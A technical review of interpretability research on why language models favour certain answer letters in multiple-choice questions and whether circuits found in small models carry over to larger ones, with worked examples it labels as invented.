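| Small | 100% | 64% | 1% |
| Medium | 57% | 8% | 0% |
| Large | 97% | 81% | 38% |
| XL | 97% | 76% | 29% |

At λ = 8, GPT-2 Small also answered every question correctly on the other four tests. These scores are far too high to reflect what a model with 124 million parameters knows. The formula adds the vector for the correct letter, so the edit appears to give the model the answer. Li and Gao state in the 2025 version of the paper that the gains extend to held-out questions without access to the correct answers. But a fixed edit would favour the same letters on every question, so GPT-2 Small would have to choose perfectly among B, C and D by itself.

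The edit subtracted u(A) equally in all three columns, yet at λ = 2 accuracy in the two smaller models was close to zero. Its effect therefore came mostly from the half that depends on λ, which outweighed the preference for "A" instead of removing it.

The success of the edit does not confirm that the edited vector was the source of the bias. Another vector in GPT-2 Small met the criteria for favouring "A" in only half of the cases and promoted words such as "and", "in" and "to", yet editing it also produced 100% accuracy on all five tests.

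Li and Gao also tried a gentler intervention, swapping the attention a head paid to "A" with the attention it paid to the correct letter, but it had much less effect. In GPT-2 Small, the swap corrected at most 2% of the answers on any test when applied to L8H1 or L10H8. It clearly succeeded only in L18H12 of GPT-2 Medium, where it corrected about 92% of answers on a test with two names as options and 24% on ARC. Li and Gao conclude that MLP layers matter more than attention heads, but the comparison is uneven because the MLP edit added eight times the vector of the correct letter, while the swap only rearranged existing attention.

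The edit moderately harmed the models' performance on other tasks. On the two-name test, written as ordinary sentences to complete, the edited models averaged 79 to 91% accuracy. Their perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose by 5 to 9%.

GPT-2 may also be a poor case for studying how a bias competes with an answer, because it barely performs the task. With one worked example in the prompt, average accuracy ranged from 47% in the Small model to 23% in XL. Since A was never correct, a model that avoided A and guessed among the other options would have averaged about 48%. The components that Li and Gao found may therefore be a fallback that determines the answer when the options' content has almost no influence.

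### How Chinchilla 70B finds the letter

A model can have some information about the answer and still be unable to produce its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on MMLU in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They scored each model by the letter it ranked highest, and separately by the option whose full text it ranked highest.

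| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model did somewhat better than chance when scored on the text of the answers, but not when scored on their letters. Only the 70B model beat chance on an artificial task that required no knowledge, just matching a given token to the option that contained it. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions were rare in their training data, not because binding an answer to its letter is inherently hard.

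They then used attribution on the 70B model, which has 5,120 attention heads in 80 layers. Just 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from one question into another, the model usually gave the letter that was correct for the first question. Their proposed account has three main steps:

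1. "Content gatherer" heads, chiefly head 18 in layer 24, attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct option and bring back information about it.
2. "Correct letter" heads, such as head 62 in layer 40, use that information to find the matching label, and copy its letter to the output.
3. Later heads probably amplify the result.

Patching showed that the content gatherer in layer 24 is important. Attribution would have missed this because the component affects the answer almost entirely indirectly. Conversely, the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this.

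The researchers also asked how a correct letter head identifies the right label. A head compares a query, computed at the end of the prompt, with a key at each label. They reduced both to three dimensions without losing performance. In that space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed roughly towards the corner for the correct letter.

The corners may stand for places in a list, so that the query means "find the second item". As a test, random capitals replaced the labels A to D, and the three-dimensional version then recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore respond partly to list position and partly to the familiar letters themselves.

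Some of the 45 components could produce a letter bias even in a model that binds well. "Single letter" heads attend mostly to one letter, whichever answer is correct. Most of the MLP layers strongly help one or two letters when those are correct, and do little for the others or harm them. But Lieberum and colleagues did not test for bias, and components that favour different letters could cancel out. They also chose six MMLU subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well, so their sample probably underrepresents the questions where a small bias would matter most.

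### Binding in later open models

Newer models can bind answers to letters at much smaller sizes than Chinchilla. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) separated this ability from knowledge with a copying task. Each prompt contains a fact, such as that corn is yellow, followed by a question about the colour of corn and four lettered options. Every model tested always gave the right colour when the prompt had no options, so a wrong letter was a failure to handle the multiple-choice format.

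The main analysis used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-1.5B and an instruct version of OLMo-7B. In OLMo, which has 32 layers, patching located the decision at layer 24 and traced it to a single attention head. Projection showed the chosen letter's score rising most at layers 26 and 29, so the model had encoded its choice before the projection showed it as a letter. The attention heads distinguished the right letter from the wrong ones, while the MLP layers raised the logits of all four letters by nearly the same amount. In GPT-2, by contrast, the MLP layers favoured "A".

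Tests with unusual labels revealed a second step. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, OLMo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to the right symbols, at layer 29 in OLMo and layer 23 in Qwen. When Wiegreffe and colleagues patched between prompts with letters and prompts with numbers, layer 29 was again decisive in OLMo. They suggest that layer 24 encodes which position is correct and layer 29 encodes the symbol at that position.

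Qwen2.5-1.5B was also fairly strongly biased towards "A" at layer 20, possibly because the token is common in text, but the bias had largely disappeared by layer 22. This looks like the same bias as GPT-2's, in a model whose later layers can correct it. However, the analysis covered only correct answers, so it would miss any question on which the bias persisted and caused a mistake.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one piece of information from a model's internal state, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A probe could already identify the winning option just after the last option, before the prompt asked for an answer. To test whether this information concerned the letter or the position, they shuffled the letters and kept the options in order. At that early point, the probe still identified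 the winning position but not the new letter, and this reversed near the place where the model must answer.

A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the state that the probe read, which had almost no effect just after the options and a large effect at the last token before the answer. The probe's result just after the options is therefore evidence that the model has identified a winning option by then, but not that the signal it read there controls the letter.

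A second experiment gives better evidence of how the steps connect. At the end of each option, the models stored a signal for whether that option was correct. Wong and colleagues changed the order of the letters or options, then replaced each option's signal with the one from the option that had the same letter in the original prompt. This restored 75 to 87% of the original letter's lost logit in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen. Matching options by content instead had almost no effect or reduced the logit further. We would expect these results if the signal marks an option as correct and a later step looks up the letter beside it.

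Both models represented the first option differently from the others internally, possibly because the representations of later options can include information about whether an earlier one was correct, while the first has no option before it. This difference could contribute to position bias, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether it does.

*Listening to the Wise Few* also describes heads that copy labels. These "select-and-copy" heads choose a label by the meaning of its option instead of its place in the list. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identified four copy heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. The same four stood out with every set of option symbols, but how strongly they attended to the symbols varied by set. Changing the symbols could therefore weaken binding even if the model understood the image equally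 well.

### A push towards a letter or weak binding

The table compares the accounts. Only the work on GPT-2 set out to explain a bias.

| Model | What raises the chosen letter | What it responds to | Signs of a letter preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M to 1.5B | Late MLP layers and some heads | The answer format, with little influence from content | "A", even with random words |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | A few heads | The right option and its label | Temporary lean towards "A" |
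| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | Individual heads not studied | The winning position, then its letter | Not tested |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | A few heads from layer 24 onwards | The right position, then its symbol | Some heads specific to a letter |
| Chinchilla 70B | Correct letter heads and specialised MLP layers | The right option's text, then its label | Heads and MLP layers that favour particular letters |

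An additive push and weak binding can work together. For a question with two options, a simple model of both is

log-odds of A over B = push + g × evidence.

The evidence is positive when it favours the option at A and negative when it favours the option at B. The factor g is the strength of binding, or how much of the evidence reaches the letters. In this invented version of the radiator question, both models have the same knowledge and the same push towards "A":

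| | Weak binding (g = 0.1) | Strong binding (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Push towards "A" | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence for "heat" | 4 | 4 |
| "Heat" at A | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, answers A | 1 + 4 = 5, answers A |
| "Heat" at B | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, answers A | 1 − 4 = −3, answers B |

The model with weak binding always answers A, as GPT-2 Large nearly did, but the same push toward A doesn't change the answer to this question when binding is strong. A bias can therefore disappear from a larger or better-trained model's answers even though the component that causes it remains.

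PriDe, which estimates a letter prior by rotating the options, would estimate the same push of 1 for both models. But rotation can't distinguish weak binding from ignorance, since either would shrink g × evidence. The copying task can, because it rules out ignorance. Removing the letters nearly eliminated GPT-3.5-turbo's bias, but this doesn't show whether a push or weak binding caused it, because removal takes away both the letter that a push would favour and the need to bind.

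A model can also identify the right option but bind it to the wrong symbol. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the labels O, E, B and P, among others. If the second option is correct and a model initially chooses "B", the usual letter for the second option, it will favour the third option, which has that label here. Subtracting a fixed prior for each letter could not correct this, because the error depends on which option is right.

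There is less direct evidence about the source of letter bias in modern instruct models. *SCOPE* (2025), a study of where to place options in tests, cites a method that removes internal nodes responsible for the bias and adds auxiliary options. If removing the nodes reduced the bias without the added options, that would suggest the bias is separable from the process that binds letters to answers, although the same nodes could also take part in binding.

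Wiegreffe and colleagues tested versions of the OLMo-7B base model saved during training on the copying task. Accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The model's size did not change, so binding depended on the amount of training. The correct letters' leads were still small at that point and grew substantially with further training. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that such small leads may explain why minor edits could change GPT-2's answers.

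On harder questions, even the fully trained model scored its chosen letter only slightly above the next one, including when it answered correctly. A modest bias towards one letter could still decide those answers, even though the model had learned to bind letters to their options almost perfectly.

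## When a small-model mechanism predicts a larger model

Finding a circuit in a large model is expensive, and most circuit research uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, as Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, point out. A result from a small model could carry over to a larger one in four respects:

- the behaviour, such as answering A too often;
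- the algorithm, meaning the steps that produce the behaviour;
- the components that carry out those steps;
- the size of the effect, such as how far a cue shifts the log-odds.

A larger model can share a mechanism with a small model without making the same errors. For example, it could have the same push towards answering "A" as GPT-2 and still answer correctly if it binds each option to its letter well.

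### Common stages of learning

The broadest evidence concerns behaviour. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It compared the probabilities each model gave to words in ordinary English sentences with simple statistics of the model's training text.

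The models went through the same stages. Their predictions at first mainly followed how common each word is, then how often it comes after the previous word, and then how often it comes after longer and longer sequences. Word frequency, these sequence statistics and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. Larger models eventually moved further from the simplest statistics, so a preference for an answer just because it is a common word may weaken with size.

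Similar behaviour is poor evidence of similar components, however. Michaelov and colleagues trained Mamba and RWKV models on the same text as a transformer, and the probabilities from all three designs soon correlated at 0.93 or more. Yet Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state instead of using ordinary attention heads. The study covered only next-word prediction in base models, not answer letters or the effects of post-training.

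### The same steps with different heads

Much of the evidence about algorithms comes from one task, indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2 Small that does this. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Inhibition heads use this signal to steer later "mover" heads away from "John", so the mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

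In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for these steps in Pythia, a family of base models that share a design and training data. For each step, they disrupted the relevant heads and measured the damage as a share of the damage from disrupting everything that could affect that step. The share was generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. Once the circuit had formed, the share stayed stable for the rest of training.

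Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost that role at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model still did the task. Larger models also used more components. Across four tasks, the correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9.

The other three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a range of years with a later year. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the weakest model ended training with similar performance. In Chinchilla, by contrast, the 70B model could answer with an option's letter but the 7B model could not. When a small model can't do a task, it has no working circuit to compare with a larger model's. Tigges and colleagues also traced the full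 algorithm only for the name task, and they caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

A stronger test is to use a small model's circuit to predict something new about a larger model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found GPT-2 Small's name circuit in GPT-2 Medium, with one head behaving differently. In Small, the heads that lower a name's score attended to all the names, while the corresponding head in Medium attended only to the repeated name and had the largest direct effect of any head.

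They then gave GPT-2 Medium a different task, in which a prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were also important in the name task. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of focusing on the wrong ones. Based on the name circuit, they made three inhibition heads and the score-lowering head attend to the two wrong colours. This raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

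That accuracy overstates what the model can do, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The edit to GPT-2's letter preference had a similar flaw. The effect on later heads is better evidence. After the change to the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer, as the circuit from the smaller model predicted. The result covers two tasks and two model sizes from one family, both under 400 million parameters.

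### Finding the matching components

Researchers can't use an attention head's number to find its counterpart in another model, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and even the layer can change between training runs. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for heads that attend mainly to the previous token in four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with only the random seed changed. In nearly all the runs, these heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training, but their positions varied. In the 14M model, some runs had them in layer 3 and others in layer 4.

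Shao and colleagues tried to learn the correspondence between models. They scored each head and MLP layer in a small model by its importance to a task, then trained a mapping that turns these scores into scores for a larger model. To test a predicted circuit, they kept its components intact, replaced the outputs of the others with outputs from an altered prompt, and measured how much of the original performance remained:

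faithfulness = (circuit − fully altered model) / (intact model − fully altered model).

They averaged this over circuits of different sizes. The table gives their results for multiple-choice questions, using the best training setting they tried for each pair. "Direct" means finding the circuit in the larger model itself. The last column, calculated from the others, is the transferred circuit's advantage over a random mapping as a share of the direct circuit's advantage.

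| Models | Random mapping | Transferred | Direct | Share of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report recovery rates of 28 to 33% for Qwen2.5, but they divide the transferred score by the direct score, so even a random mapping would recover about 23%. Transfer from Llama-3 1B to 3B appears near-perfect partly because the direct method, which serves as the baseline, did less than half as well in the 3B model as in the 8B model.

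The small model's scores did contain useful information, since shuffling them in the 1B to 3B test cut the result from 0.48 to 0.27. Matching each layer of the small model to the layer at the same relative depth in the larger one did no better than the random mapping. Training the mapping required interventions on the larger model, so this method cannot predict a model that nobody has examined.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports higher correspondence over a larger gap in model size. It matched connections by how their activity correlated and found overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between circuits in Llama-7B and Llama-70B, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 between models from different families. Overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, though, because two circuits can share many connections while only one reproduces its model's behaviour.

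### Two kinds of attention

Model design can also affect how many components a circuit appears to have. In multi-head attention, every head computes its own query, keys and values. The query and keys determine where the head attends, and the values are the information it copies. In grouped-query attention, each head has its own query, but several heads share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values per layer, so seven heads share each set.

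*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares Pythia, which uses multi-head attention, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to switch off, starting with the most important, to do 80% damage to each task. The tasks were the name task, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew.

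| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Multi-head | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Multi-head | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Multi-head | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within each family, the number of ablations needed showed no consistent trend with model size, but Qwen2.5 needed fewer than Pythia on every task. (The paper's text gives eight ablations instead of one for facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B.) Venkatesh concludes that attention type predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does.

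The comparison can't establish that attention is the cause. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the fact prompts were formatted differently for each family. The way removals are counted may also explain part of the gap. Removing a shared set of values disrupts every head that uses it, so six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disrupt up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B.

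Ablating a single head can also break a task even if the head isn't part of a circuit specific to that task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical head was in the first attention layer for both names and facts. That layer might do general processing that most tasks depend on. Venkatesh's control for the name task, a random head from a middle layer, doesn't rule out that possibility. The results are still a good reason not to extrapolate a circuit's size from Pythia to a larger model of another design.

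Post-training may matter as well. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) conclude from five Qwen models that their circuit measure for sycophancy varied more with post-training generation than with parameter count. However, the measure differed more than fourfold between two models of the same generation.

### What fine-tuning preserves

A tuned model starts with its base model's weights, so researchers can look for the same components in the same places. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-7B and three tuned versions in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each prompt listed the object in each of seven boxes, and the model had to name the object in one of them. In Llama-7B, 72 attention heads were enough to match the full model's accuracy. The researchers then kept only those 72 heads in the tuned models, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages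 and leaving the MLP layers in place.

| Model | Tuned on | Full model | Base model's 72 heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, added weights only | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% |

Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points. The original 72 heads alone accounted for 6 or 7 of those points, and the rest required more components. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72 and worked in the same way, tracking the position of the correct box and then fetching the object from that position. Copying the outputs of Goat's fetching heads into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to Goat's level.

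In this experiment, tuning preserved the algorithm and most of its original components but changed the size of the effect. But the base model could already do the task, and none of the three tuned versions was trained with preference optimisation, so the experiment is weak evidence about a heuristic that post-training introduces, such as giving in when a user objects without giving a reason. The base model may have no circuit for that behaviour, or only parts that post-training later combines.

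### Predicting the size of an effect

The size of an effect is the hardest of the four to extrapolate. In Li and colleagues' four-option test, the spread in accuracy between positions fell by more than half from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-235B had a spread of 12.1 points. If the spread had kept falling at the same proportional rate as size grew, it would have been about 1 point, or about 4 counting only the parameters the model uses per token.

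Predicting the push and the margin separately might work better, because a spread combines them. Even so, two models can share an algorithm but differ in how strongly each step acts. In Trott's experiment, the heads that attend to the previous token appeared slightly earlier in larger models and became more selective.

### Trott's criteria

Trott proposes five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond:

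- Functional: their components do the same job.
- Developmental: they appear at similar points in training.
- Positional: they occupy similar layers or relative depths.
- Relational: they interact with other components in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Functional correspondence is the minimum, and it may also be sufficient, since two components that do the same job are the same mechanism for most purposes. Trott agrees that the other four kinds of correspondence are not necessary, but argues that they make a match more convincing and help explain differences between models. For example, the name circuit in Pythia has functional and relational correspondence across sizes, but the positions of its individual heads change.

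Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model, so nobody will need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe which models are alike and why. He also acknowledges that the available models are not a representative sample, because developers build them for their own commercial or research purposes. A circuit found in ten open models may therefore be less general than it appears.

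Trott expects a mechanism to generalise more readily if its function is closely tied to predicting the next token. A component that makes frequent tokens more likely would fit this description, and it could favour "A" because "A" is a frequent token. A bias towards "A" would be less likely to appear elsewhere if it came from one developer's tuning data, where "A" was the correct answer more often than the other options.

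None of the five criteria covers the size of an effect, so two models could match on all of them and still differ in how often the mechanism changes an answer.

### Testing a letter push in a larger model

Suppose a researcher knows that late MLP layers in GPT-2 favour the label "A", and suspects that a larger model prefers A for the same reason. The researcher first needs to measure the larger model's preference for A separately from its knowledge of the answer and any preference for options in a certain position. With a two-option question, the researcher can do this by varying whether the correct option is labelled A or B and, independently, whether it is listed first or second.

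| Correct option | Its lead in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Labelled A, listed first | 3.5 |
| Labelled A, listed second | 2.9 |
| Labelled B, listed first | 1.1 |
| Labelled B, listed second | 0.5 |

The average of the four, 2.0, is the margin with the effects of letter and position averaged out. The push towards "A" is

(average lead when labelled A − average lead when labelled B) / 2 = (3.2 − 0.8) / 2 = 1.2.

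The same calculation for position gives a push of 0.3 towards the first option. The researcher repeats these calculations for many questions in both models and compares the letter push on questions with similar margins. If the larger model's margins are all higher, the researcher needs harder questions. The copying task from the previous section can then distinguish weak binding from a lack of knowledge.

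The researcher next identifies components by their function. For each head and each MLP value vector, the researcher calculates the direct contribution to the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B", then averages it over the four versions. Averaging cancels contributions that follow the correct option or the first position, but keeps any constant contribution towards "A". Half of the questions are enough to choose the components, which leaves the other half for testing them.

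The researcher then switches off the chosen components. A common method, mean ablation, replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. It would fail here because the average output of a component that always favours "A" still favours "A". Setting the output to zero removes this preference, but also everything else the component does. The test therefore needs a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind, in the same layers and with outputs of similar size. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, includes both random and size-matched comparisons and repeats the search on resampled data.

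| | Push towards "A" | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Chosen components off | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Random components off, average of 100 draws | 1.1 | 1.9 |

In this invented result, the chosen components account for three quarters of the push and hardly affect the margin. If the margin had also fallen to 0.2, the components would also have had another useful function, and the remaining push of 0.3 could still flip the answer. If the push had stayed at 1.2, the components might have no role, or others might have compensated for their loss.

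A result in one prompt format needs repeating in others, with different letters, with brackets and in a chat template. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the name circuit from GPT-2 Small on prompts that repeat both names, where the algorithm attributed to the circuit should fail. The full model's lead for the right name fell from 3.5 to 2.1, and to 1.2 when the right name appeared three times. The circuit alone kept a lead of 2.7 to 3.2 throughout, because the test had cut off the inputs that would have reduced it. When the researchers searched for a circuit again on the new prompts, they found all the original heads, with some additional connections.

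A circuit's success in a new format therefore does not prove that the full model works the same way, so researchers have to compare the circuit with the full model. A circuit may also cover only some versions of a task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a Llama-3.1-8B circuit for arithmetic with three numbers also worked with two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work with three.

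The last comparison is between base and tuned checkpoints. The researcher tests the base model's components in the tuned model and then searches the tuned model from scratch, since tuning may have added others. The possible outcomes support different conclusions:

| Outcome in the larger model | Conclusion it would support |
|---|---|
| No letter push at any margin tested | There is no letter preference to explain on these questions, though opposing components could be cancelling out |
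| A position push but no letter push | The preference for A comes from its place in the list, so the proposed mechanism is wrong |
| A letter push, but the chosen components do no better than random ones | The behaviour carries over, but its cause remains unknown |
| The chosen components reduce the push much more than random ones, in one format | A late-layer letter push helps to cause the preference in that format |
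| The same result in several formats | The mechanism is a general part of how this model answers lettered questions |
| The result holds in the base model but not in the tuned one | Tuning removed, replaced or outweighed the mechanism |
| The result holds in both, with pushes of different sizes | The mechanism survives tuning, but its strength must be measured in each checkpoint |
| The result holds at several sizes and in several families | The mechanism is a reasonable prediction for a similar untested model, but its strength is not |

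Outside researchers can't switch off components in closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They can still vary the answer letters and their positions to test for a letter preference, and estimate its strength from repeated answers if the developer doesn't provide probabilities. These tests can confirm or rule out a preference, but a confirmed preference could come from a mechanism unlike GPT-2's.
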